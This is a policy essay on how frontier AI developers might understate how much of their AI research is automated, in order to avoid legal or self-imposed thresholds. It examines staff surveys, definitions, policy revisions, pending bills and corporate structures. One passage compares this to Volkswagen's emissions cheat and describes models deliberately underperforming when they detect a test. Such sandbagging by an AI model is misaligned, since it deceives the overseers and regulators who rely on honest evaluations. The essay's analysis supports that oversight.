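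Anthropic also cited a survey in which staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive (the geometric mean). It calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, because researchers also need computing power to try out ideas at scale. It thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. If the pace of progress grows as productivity raised to a fixed power *e*, this implies *e* = ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold productivity gain then speeds progress up by 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times. Had Anthropic estimated *e* at 0.5 instead, the same survey would have implied a doubling. A company that can choose this number has considerable control over the finding, and few outsiders have the data to estimate it independently.

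### The February survey

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests, so Anthropic's finding in February rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, examined that finding and provides the best-documented case of how choices about measurement can lower a figure.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 49%. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, but the survey could not have shown this even if all 16 respondents had chosen that answer.

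Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic does not seem to have checked whether anyone who gave the low answer had also misunderstood the question.

Checking only the yes answers lowers the count even if every conversation is fair. Suppose that 4 of 16 people believe a model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group tick the wrong box. The survey records six yes answers, three of them mistaken. If the company contacts only those six people, it corrects the three mistakes and ends up with a count of three, missing the fourth believer, who ticked no.

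One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the summary of its original review, METR described this as counting a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic could have accurately written that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement and prepared a second version of the review to reflect that, but recommended that readers use the original.

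The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter safeguard level at stake, and its opening line told staff that their answers would be a main input to the decision about that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. It asked about "modest" improvements, but Anthropic left out that word when it described the survey in the risk report. A respondent who doubted that modest improvements would be enough could still have thought that a large engineering effort would succeed.

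Anthropic's choice of respondents had a more ambiguous effect. The company included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles to make the group more representative. Respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, which Anthropic noted was lower than in earlier surveys of its heaviest users. A broad sample is suited to measuring how much AI helps the average employee, but heavy users are better placed to judge what the model can do at its best.

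METR rated the coarse answers and the reliance on people's judgement of AI's effects as significant problems, and the framing, follow-ups and small sample as minor ones. It saw no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had received only summaries of the follow-ups. It also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only set the direction.

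METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible account of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its survey could not establish it, and a regulator without METR's other evidence would have had little basis for judging the risk.

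### What replaced the survey

METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements on 25 March. In April, Anthropic published another survey, of 18 people, about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic did not contact any of them to clarify, but predicted that the numbers would have fallen if it had. It said the results were consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher.

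In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz objected to this standard because almost any mixed result is consistent with a model being below the threshold. To rule the capability out, the answers would have to be *inconsistent* with the model being above it, and they weren't.

| Document (2026) | Staff survey on replacing an entry-level researcher | Main ground for finding the threshold unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report, February (Opus 4.6) | 16 people; high answers followed up | The survey |
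| System card, April (Mythos Preview) | 18 people; no follow-up | One officer's judgement of daily use |
| System card, July (Opus 5) | None reported | Daily use, with internal measures of speed |

The method changed, but it didn't become easier to check. For Mythos Preview, the main evidence was the qualitative judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and watched how research was going. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgement was hard to make clear to outsiders, and it listed examples of the model's mistakes to illustrate it. For Opus 5, the company again gave most weight to daily use, and it published only some of its internal measures of acceleration, for competitive reasons. METR could criticise the February survey because the survey had a written question, a fixed set of answers and 16 responses, whereas an officer's impression gives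 outsiders much less to examine.

The measurement improved somewhat in August, because an outsider with access to CoBench's problems could in principle reproduce its score. By then, according to Mowshowitz, a substantial number of engineers thought Anthropic might be able to replace junior staff within several months.

### Why staff misjudge their own speed

A productivity survey can mislead even if nobody intends it to. An engineer who says that AI doubles their speed is comparing this week's work with how fast they think they would have worked without it. They must also decide how to count work they would otherwise have skipped. If AI takes one hour to build a chart that would have taken eight hours by hand, but nobody would have built it by hand, AI hasn't saved seven hours of research.

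In a trial published in 2025, METR measured how large the error can be. It recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who chose 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. AI increased it by 19%, but afterwards they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

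Those tools are long outdated, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The gap between the programmers' beliefs and the measured effect still matters, and it was METR's reason for doubting that Anthropic's staff could judge such effects accurately. But the programmers overestimated how much AI helped them, and if Anthropic's staff did the same, the February survey overstated AI's help.

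METR ran into a different problem when it repeated the experiment with newer tools. In February 2026, it estimated that AI now cut working time by 18% for returning participants and 4% for new recruits, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others withheld the tasks where they would miss it most. The remaining tasks were those where AI helped least, which lowered the estimate. METR considered the results unreliable and began redesigning the study. A developer that used such a trial to measure its own automation would get a low figure without doing anything improper, and the figure might become less accurate as its staff relied more on AI.

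A developer can also influence the result by choosing how to average it. Suppose five employees report productivity gains of 30%, 60%, 100%, 300% and 700%. The median gain is 100% and the mean is 238%. A geometric average, which multiplies the five productivity multiples (1.3, 1.6, 2, 4 and 8) together and takes the fifth root, gives a gain of 166%. Anthropic reported a median in February and a geometric average in April, so the rise from twofold to fourfold productivity between the two surveys partly reflects the change in averaging method. A law with a threshold of 150% would have to specify which average to use.

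### Tuning performance to the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear example of a product built to pass a measurement. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing illegal software in nearly half a million of them. The software recognised an official emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. It switched the pollution controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

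An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to perform badly on research tasks when it recognises a test. Models already notice fairly often that they are being tested. Anthropic recorded elevated levels of this awareness during its safety assessment of Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models. No AI developer is publicly known to have used this awareness to stay under a threshold.

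An AI developer's position differs from Volkswagen's in several ways. A carmaker has to pass a test that the government designed, whereas an AI developer usually designs its own and can get a low result without hidden software. A developer avoiding a trigger also wants its model to do worse in the test than in normal use, whereas Volkswagen needed its cars to do better. Underperformance is easier to arrange and harder to prove, because a poor score may simply mean a poor model. Anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust, but no outsider can measure a company's internal research without the company's cooperation. Finally, American law already banned emissions "defeat devices", whereas a research automation trigger would need its own rule against weakening a model for a test. That rule would have to cover choosing an inferior scaffold as well as deliberately training the model to underperform.

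### Telling weak method from deliberate shaping

Honest mistakes should fall in both directions, so an outsider can start by listing a developer's choices and noting which way each pushed the result. In the February survey, the coarse answers, the framing, the one-sided follow-ups, the missing response and the omission of "modest" all favoured a low finding. If each had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, all five would have favoured a low finding only about 3% of the time. But the choices weren't independent, because a team that sincerely expected to rule the capability out could have made all of them without meaning to mislead. METR was also looking for weaknesses in the case for low risk, not for errors in the other direction.

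Other evidence points away from deliberate shaping. Anthropic published the 0.613 score although it was above the line, disclosed the five high answers in its system card, and gave METR the survey questions. It also had little to gain from avoiding a higher finding, which would have required it to explain how it was handling the risk of models pursuing their own goals. It had already promised to publish reports on that risk for its most capable models. *C* in the earlier model was therefore low, and the same answers would deserve more suspicion if it were high.

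Motive is hard to establish after the fact, so a regulator would do better to remove the developer's choices beforehand. The developer could register its questions, scoring threshold and rules for follow-ups before it tests the model, and would then have to explain any departure from them. It would also help to follow METR's recommendations for the survey, which are to use neutral wording, include more respondents, and either offer an answer such as "under 1%" or let respondents enter any percentage. For comparison, METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 for its study of how people use AI in their jobs.

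Outsiders also need to see each person's first answer, any later answer, and the messages in between. METR learned about the missing response only because Anthropic told it. After an earlier review of Anthropic, in 2025, METR conceded that it had taken many of the company's claims on trust and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the 2026 review but did not use it, and it redacted nothing.

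The most informative check resembles the road test that exposed Volkswagen. An outside examiner could rerun the official test with the scaffold, prompts and computing budget that the company's engineers normally use. A small difference would suggest that the reported score was fair. If the score jumped, as it did from 190-fold to 427-fold, the examiner could ask when the better scaffold became available, who knew about it, and why the company hadn't used it in the official test.

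## Defining research tasks and human involvement narrowly

When a legal trigger depends on the share of research that AI does, someone has to decide which work counts as done by AI (the numerator) and which counts as research (the denominator). A developer that can influence either decision can lower its share without changing how anyone works. An outside examiner could then rerun every test fairly and still get a figure that is too low, because the law's definitions would count the wrong things.

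### One hundred work packages

Suppose a company divides a month of research into 100 work packages, such as cleaning a dataset or running a set of experiments. AI writes the code in 90 of them. It completes 40 on its own, and a person then approves each one. In 5, AI also chooses the question to investigate.

| What makes a package "automated" | Automated share |
|---|---|
| AI wrote the code | 90% |
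| AI completed the work alone, whoever approved it afterwards | 40% |
| AI chose the direction | 5% |
| AI completed the work alone and no person approved it | 0% |

All four figures are accurate, so an honest auditor would confirm them. If the threshold were 50%, the obligations would apply to the company only under the definition based on code.

The company can also enlarge the denominator by counting management tasks, such as job interviews, budget meetings and planning sessions, which are arguably part of research. If people carry out 100 of these tasks in the month and each counts as a package, the share of packages in which AI wrote the code falls from 90 out of 100 (90%) to 90 out of 200 (45%).

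A company could also lower AI's share by changing the size of packages. If it merges the 90 packages with AI-written code into 9 large ones, AI's share becomes 9 out of 19, or 47%. Weighting packages by time would prevent this, but the law would have to specify whether to count the time actually spent or the time a person would have needed. Suppose each of the original packages would take a person 40 hours, and AI does its 90 in an hour each. AI then accounts for 90 of the 490 hours spent, or 18%, but 90% of the hours a person would have needed. If the law counted time spent, AI's measured share would shrink as AI got faster.

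### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic's own figures for 2026 vary almost as widely. The company disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to the Chinese financial news item *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month, put the share of AI research and development that Claude led in August at 26%, up from under 1% in February.

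The 90% figure counts only code, so it leaves out work such as deciding what to build and interpreting results. It also depends on which code the company includes. The Decoder, an AI news site, covered an earlier Anthropic report in which Claude's share was over 80% for production code and over 90% when scripts and experimental code were included. Headlines also differ on which code the figure covers. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) applies it to Anthropic's code, while LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) applies it to the code of Claude itself.

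Even a count of code may need checking. According to the same filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, people wrote the other 10%, which is more than 4.5 times as much per engineer as people and AI together produced in 2024. That is hard to believe, so either Claude's share by volume is closer to 98% or the two figures count code differently.

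The 26% figure is closer to what a legislator would care about, but it involves more judgement. According to Huamani (2026), *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision. About 90% of the work is done in "collaboration", with Claude doing large chunks under close human direction. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the larger one must include some of the work that Claude leads. None of the work was completely autonomous. A law with a threshold of 50% would therefore cover Anthropic if it counted code or collaboration, but not if it counted only work that Claude leads or does fully autonomously.

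Anthropic's models rated who led each piece of work. A model can rate far more tasks than the 16 people in the February staff survey could have, and apply the same instructions to each. But Anthropic writes those instructions, and changing "most of a task" to "nearly all of a task" could considerably lower the share of work counted as led by AI. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar figures using a public methodology, which would make such a change easier to spot. It also expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. That might happen because people had taken work back, or because high figures that once impressed investors had become a liability, giving the company a reason to report lower ones.

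### Approval in name only

In the work-package example, human approval cut the automated share from 40% to zero. Approval can be a valuable safeguard if the reviewer understands the work, has time to examine it and is free to reject it. But someone can also approve work by clicking a button without really looking at it.

The scale of automated research makes it tempting for developers to have people approve results with little review. Huamani reports that Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August. If each produced one result a day for a person to approve, the company would need 625 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per result, but only about 63 at one minute. The shorter reviews would cost far less, and the records would look the same because a person would have approved every result in both cases.

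A high approval rate, even 99%, could mean that reviewers are careless or that the AI is doing good work. An examiner could find out which by adding deliberately flawed results to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a similar difficulty. It restricts some decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies have a reason to add a person at the end. The EU's data protection authorities warn in their guidance that token review is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A research automation trigger could use the same test, although a reviewer with full authority may still have only a minute to check each result.

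Counting approved work as human work gives a company a reason to keep people involved, but the company gets the same relief for 63 hurried reviewers as for 625 careful ones. A law could instead count the 40 packages as automated and offer lighter duties to a developer whose reviewers catch most of the planted errors.

### Research under another name

Much of the work that improves a model doesn't look like research. A team might write software that generates practice problems for training, and the company could classify this as internal tooling. Engineers who fix failures in a coding product might use the same fixes in the next model, and the company could call that product work. If AI does most of this work, excluding it from the research category lowers the reported share of research that is automated.

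A company can lower its automated share more efficiently by adding human tasks than by relabelling automated ones. To get from 90% to 75%, the company in the example could add 20 human tasks, giving 90 automated tasks out of 120. With relabelling, it would have to remove 60 of the packages with AI-written code, leaving 30 out of 40. An auditor would probably notice if more than half of a company's research had been relabelled as tooling, but 20 extra planning meetings are easier to miss, so a legislator might do well to define which human tasks count first.

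The wording of two American bills limits relabelling. The U.S. House of Representatives bill on AI incident reporting refers to the "research, development, evaluation, engineering, or improvement" of advanced AI systems, so calling a project engineering would not exempt it. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, whether the company records it as an immediate expense or a long-term investment. The bill uses this total to identify large developers, but the same technique would also work for measuring automation. Neither bill specifies how to treat work with two purposes, such as fixes that improve both a current product and a future model.

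Job titles create a related problem, because Anthropic's condition about replacing its staff refers to "Research Scientists and Research Engineers". The company could make the condition harder to meet by giving those titles to managers whose work is hard to automate, or easier to meet by taking the titles away from them, even if its models didn't change. A regulator copying this condition would need to list the job functions it covers.

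### The last human task

"Full" automation is the easiest kind for a company to deny. If one senior scientist still chose between two projects each month, the company could correctly say that AI had not replaced its entire staff. If people still did 1% of the work and AI did the rest almost instantly, the company could get through up to 100 times as much work without having fully automated its research.

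The word "autonomous" causes problems in reporting rules as well as in thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires risk reports to cover internal models that the company judges to pose significant additional risks, including at least those it is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". An internal model that received a short human instruction each morning might fall outside that minimum, and the company would then decide whether it posed significant additional risks.

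Drafters still have a decent reason to write "full", because it describes a definite and alarming situation, while people could argue about where "most" or "substantial" begins. To address the problem with "full", Anthropic adds an alternative condition based on the pace of progress, which its models could meet while a few people still had work to do. However, that condition needs a baseline, and the baseline has changed several times.

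### The wording of the AI Incident Reporting Act

The scope of the automation clause in the U.S. House of Representatives bill, (b)(2)(D), depends on a few words. The clause covers evidence that a model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the implications could be serious. The version dated 23 June 2026 gives developers seven days to report.

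The word "unprompted" could exclude almost all automated research from the bill's automation clause. AI agents normally start work when someone instructs them, and Anthropic's definition of work that Claude leads includes a high-level prompt. Read literally, the clause would let a company automate all its research without reporting anything, as long as a person typed the first request. The word may be meant to separate what a model does on its own initiative from what testers elicit. A more generous reading would cover a model that is asked to fix a bug and then decides to redesign the training run. The bill's clause on models that evade oversight addresses testing more precisely. It excludes behaviour that appears solely in an evaluation designed to produce it, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how it would act there. The automation clause could adopt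 similar language.

The word "demonstrated" limits the duty to what a model has already shown it can do, so the government doesn't receive a large number of forecasts. But it would also exclude a finding like Anthropic's in November, which was based partly on expectations about future models. A developer could avoid demonstrating a capability by not running the necessary experiment, for instance by never letting a model attempt a complete research project under controlled conditions.

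Without "materially", a model that completed lines of code for a programmer would be reportable. But the bill sets no numerical threshold for the word, so a cautious lawyer might treat a 10% increase in speed as material, while a bolder one might count only a doubling and cite the thresholds in company policies as the industry's standard. The Secretary of Commerce could narrow this range of interpretations, since the bill calls for guidelines and requires the regulations to minimise unnecessary ambiguity.

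The condition about the developer's beliefs means that companies don't have to report harmless improvements to the government. It also gives them a reason not to assess what faster research would mean for national security, because a company with no written assessment can more easily maintain that it held no such belief. "Reasonably believes" does not clearly cover a developer that *should* have believed something but didn't. Leading companies would struggle to rely on this, though, because they have warned the public so often. Huamani quotes Anthropic's view that models which speed up their own development could be harder for people to understand or control.

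Other words make the clause broader. A model need only have the *ability* to accelerate research, so a developer can't avoid the clause by leaving that ability unused. Either acceleration or automation is enough, which avoids a choice between measuring how fast research goes and how much of it is automated. But the clause applies only to a "covered model" designated by the Secretary, and the bill doesn't define "advanced" AI systems.

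The clauses on cyberattacks and weapons are broader than the automation clause. They cover capabilities that "could" materially help an attacker, and they don't require the model to act unprompted or to have demonstrated anything. The automation clause would be as broad if the drafters dropped "when unprompted" and wrote "could materially accelerate or automate". The Secretary could also close the gap without Congress, because the bill allows new categories of reportable activity to be added by regulation.

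### Thresholds that companies rewrite

A company that writes its own threshold can change the wording instead of looking for loopholes in it. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research, and it publishes the old versions alongside the new ones.

| Version | Threshold | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Lower level: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Higher level: two average years of growth in effective training compute within one year | Kept from version 2.1, which separated the two levels for clarity |
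| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Ambiguous thresholds; safeguards that one company could not achieve alone |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace the entire research staff, or progress doubles compared with the rate expected without significant AI help | Readers could have taken the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
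| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without such help | Steady progress that depends on AI should not count |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the higher level as two years' growth in effective training compute within a single year, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Effective training compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in methods. Anthropic estimated that it grew 4.2-fold a year from extra computing, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after the main training run, which multiply to about 35-fold. Two years' growth is therefore 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. The estimate was rough, but the company couldn't change the historical period when a new model arrived.

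On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the level. The timing is suspicious, but Anthropic avoided little by removing it, except an awkward announcement that a model had reached it, because the level no longer carried heavy duties. It required a certain standard of security, which Anthropic had introduced for relevant models in May 2025, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models were acceptable. Anthropic was already publishing reports on those risks.

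The consequences of reaching the higher level changed more. Version 2.2 required at least enough security to stop states from stealing the model, and the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 turned the toughest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. In the earlier model's terms, Anthropic reduced *C*, the cost of crossing the threshold. A company that can reduce *C* has much less need to understate its automation, and nine months later Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold.

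Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, because models clearly approached a threshold but could not be shown to have passed it. Second, it argued that some of the safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

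The staff surveys showed that the threshold is ambiguous, but ambiguity alone does not justify lighter duties. A company could assume that an unclear threshold has been crossed, as Anthropic did with biological risks. The argument about rivals is stronger, at least for measures that would make a company lose its lead. It is weaker for cheap measures such as keeping records.

Anthropic's critics had understood the original policy as a promise that the company would keep even when doing so became inconvenient. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the day Anthropic rewrote the policy, predicted that some people would be upset at the move away from hard commitments, but argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Version 2.2 supports this, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about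 to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic therefore used a freedom it had openly reserved, but that freedom also supports much of the critics' objection, because a promise with that footnote was never very binding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) later changed the baseline from the fixed years 2018–2024 to the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe that rate, so the company has to estimate it. The revision also added the condition about replacing the research staff, which gave the company another way to meet the threshold. The changelog describes the revisions as mostly clarifications, with "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

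Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) then made the acceleration condition harder to meet. Suppose the fastest sustained progress without AI was 1 unit a year. Suppose also that data and easy ideas are running out, so progress without AI would now be only 0.6 units, but AI raises it to 1.3. Under version 3.1, the company compares 1.3 with 0.6, and the condition is met because progress has more than doubled. Under version 3.4, it must also compare 1.3 with 1, and the condition fails because 1.3 is less than double. Version 3.4 also requires that continuing the trend seem *likely* to bring greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it *could*.

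Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress, and its explanation is reasonable given that aim. It conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". A legislator worried about people losing their role in research would prefer the April wording, because the company in the example now depends on AI for more than half of its progress.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the August finding that the threshold was unmet compared the pace of research with what it would have been without AI, so the April wording would probably have led to the same finding. The tighter July definition did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long.

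Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps to write the definition of the threshold, interprets it and supplies evidence about whether the models meet it. The officer and the chief executive propose revisions to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it need not give advance notice or get permission from anyone outside the company. In April, the officer's impressions were the main evidence that the threshold had not been met.

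OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reserved similar freedoms. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions give outsiders something to check. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser. Under it, the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

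### Who may move a legal threshold

The FRONTIER Act would give company frameworks legal force while leaving much of the wording to the companies. Under the text of 22 July 2026, a large developer would have to publish a framework, identify the risk thresholds it uses and comply with them, and an independent auditor would check its compliance every year. But the developer could change the framework without approval, as long as it published a justification within 30 days of any material change. It could therefore loosen its definition of automated research and pass an audit against the new version. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could prevent this, but they would not have to address automated research.

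The bill is stricter about its coverage thresholds, which determine which developers have duties. Besides the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model, a "large" developer must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, counting its affiliates. The U.S. House text allows the Under Secretary to increase any of these figures by regulation but gives no power to lower them.

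A sensible reason to raise the thresholds is that computing gets cheaper and prices rise, so fixed figures gradually cover smaller companies that pose little danger. But better algorithms are a reason against raising them. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, then after two years a developer can match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations with about a ninth as many. A specialised model for automating research could then be as capable as one the bill covers today and still fall below the threshold.

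The bill instructs the Under Secretary to choose the threshold levels that best capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, but the review required every two years covers only whether to raise them. If officials concluded that a threshold was too high, they would have to ask Congress to change it. A research automation trigger with the same provision would have the same weakness. If officials set it at 50% and then found serious risks at 30%, they could not lower it themselves, and every developer between those figures would have a reason to oppose a change in the law.

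## Spreading work across companies, contractors and models

However well a law defines automated research, it must also specify whose research to count. A developer can lower its measured level of automation by moving work to a company or model that the law counts separately.

Suppose a developer's research comes to 1,000 units of work a year and AI does 600 of them, or 60%. The developer moves 400 of the automated units to a contractor, which does them with the same AI models and sends back the results. The developer now reports 200 automated units out of 600, or 33%. AI does all of the contractor's work, but the contractor may be too small for the law to cover. Across the two companies, AI still does 600 of the 1,000 units.

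With a threshold of 50%, the developer could move much less. Moving 200 units would leave 400 automated units out of 800, which is exactly 50%, so moving one more would put it below the threshold. A developer that starts with 90% of its work automated would have to move just over 800 of its 1,000 units, which is nearly all its automated work.

### What each route costs

A developer could most easily move its automated research to a subsidiary. It would incorporate the automated research team as a separate company, keep full ownership, and go on sharing staff, code and chips with it. The developer gives up almost nothing by doing this, so it has good reason to do it if the law ignores subsidiaries. A foreign subsidiary is harder to set up, because the developer may have to move people and get permission to export chips or models, but the regulator may be unable to regulate work done there.

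In a spin-out, the developer moves the team into a new company, sells most of the shares to outside investors and keeps perhaps 30%. It loses most of the profits and its formal control, but it can recover much of that control by contract, for instance through an exclusive licence to the results or an option to buy the company back. Two developers could also set up a joint venture with equal stakes, so that neither controls it alone, but each would then share its discoveries with a rival.

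A developer can use a contractor without owning any part of it. But the developer has to let outsiders work with its code and best models, which it normally guards closely, and its research slows down. If an AI agent completes an experiment in four hours, a team can run six rounds a day, but only three if security checks and file transfers between the companies add four hours to each round. The same delay would add little to an experiment that takes human researchers two weeks, so this kind of separation slows automated research proportionally more.

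A developer could also rent its models and computing power to an independent startup that automates AI research for itself, then license whatever the startup discovers. That work would be hard to describe as the developer's own. But the developer couldn't choose what the startup researched, and a competitor might buy the results first.

### Who counts as part of the company

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both add up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Both laws cover control exercised "directly or indirectly", so subsidiaries, their own subsidiaries and sister companies all count as affiliates. A spin-out counts only if the developer still controls it, and an independent contractor doesn't count.

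New York's definition of a "person" also includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". That might let officials treat a developer and a closely tied contractor as a single person, though a broad reading would also cover every long-term supplier. But the law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and a developer could fund that research.

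New York originally planned to base its heavier duties on a $100 million threshold for spending on computing, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. It then switched to California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easy to check, but a research company funded by investors rather than sales can grow very large without reaching $500 million.

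The FRONTIER Act deals with this by counting spending as well. It has three tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on new models at release; report safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit; registration |
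| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, which reports at least every six months |

The money tests include affiliates and cover the past 36 months, so companies could also avoid them through timing. A company must meet both tests to enter a tier, so it can stay out by keeping either its revenue or its AI spending down. A company with revenue of $4.9 billion would avoid the top tier even if it had spent $60 billion on AI.

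If a developer pays a contractor $3 billion for automated research, the $3 billion still counts toward the developer's spending, because the U.S. House of Representatives text counts amounts "paid or incurred". Moving the research to a spin-out would reduce the developer's spending figure if outside investors paid for the research and the spin-out wasn't an affiliate.

The bill's definition of an affiliate is oddly narrow. It covers an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. It doesn't mention direct control or define "control". Read literally, it excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly but includes that subsidiary's own subsidiary.

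Suppose a developer has had revenue of $4 billion and AI spending of $8 billion over the period, and a subsidiary it owns directly has had revenue of $2 billion and AI spending of $3 billion. Their combined revenue of $6 billion and AI spending of $11 billion put the developer in the top tier. On the literal reading, only the developer's own figures count, and both are below the thresholds for that tier.

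A court would probably resist that reading, because it creates a pointless distinction and the drafters seem to have just shortened the usual formula. But the developer's lawyers could reply that California and New York had already shown how to write "directly or indirectly", and that Congress chose other words. Adding "directly or" would remove the ambiguity. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that committees cleared over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, so there is still time to make the change.

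The same bill is much stricter about emergencies. If the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the suspension order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. Unless the order says otherwise, it extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Contractors and spin-outs would find such an order hard to evade. The bill has no comparable rule for deciding whom it covers.

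Its ownership disclosures don't fill the gap either. A large developer would have to name anyone who owns at least 5% of it, or at least 50% if it is publicly traded, but not the companies in which it owns stakes. A developer's 30% stake in a spin-out would be disclosed only if the spin-out were itself a large developer and privately held.

### When adding affiliates lowers the figure

Adding affiliates together always raises a total such as revenue, but it can lower a share. Suppose the developer with 600 automated units out of 1,000 also owns a robotics laboratory where people do all 500 units of research. Combining the two lowers the automated share from 60% to 40% (600 out of 1,500), which is below a group-wide threshold of 50%.

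A law that tested each company separately as well as the group would catch this developer, whose own share is still 60%. But the developer could then move 201 automated units to the robotics laboratory. Its own share would drop to just under 50%, the laboratory's would be 29%, and the group's would still be 40%. Only the total of 600 automated units stays the same throughout, which is an argument for measuring the group's total automated work as well as the automated share.

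### Splitting capability across models

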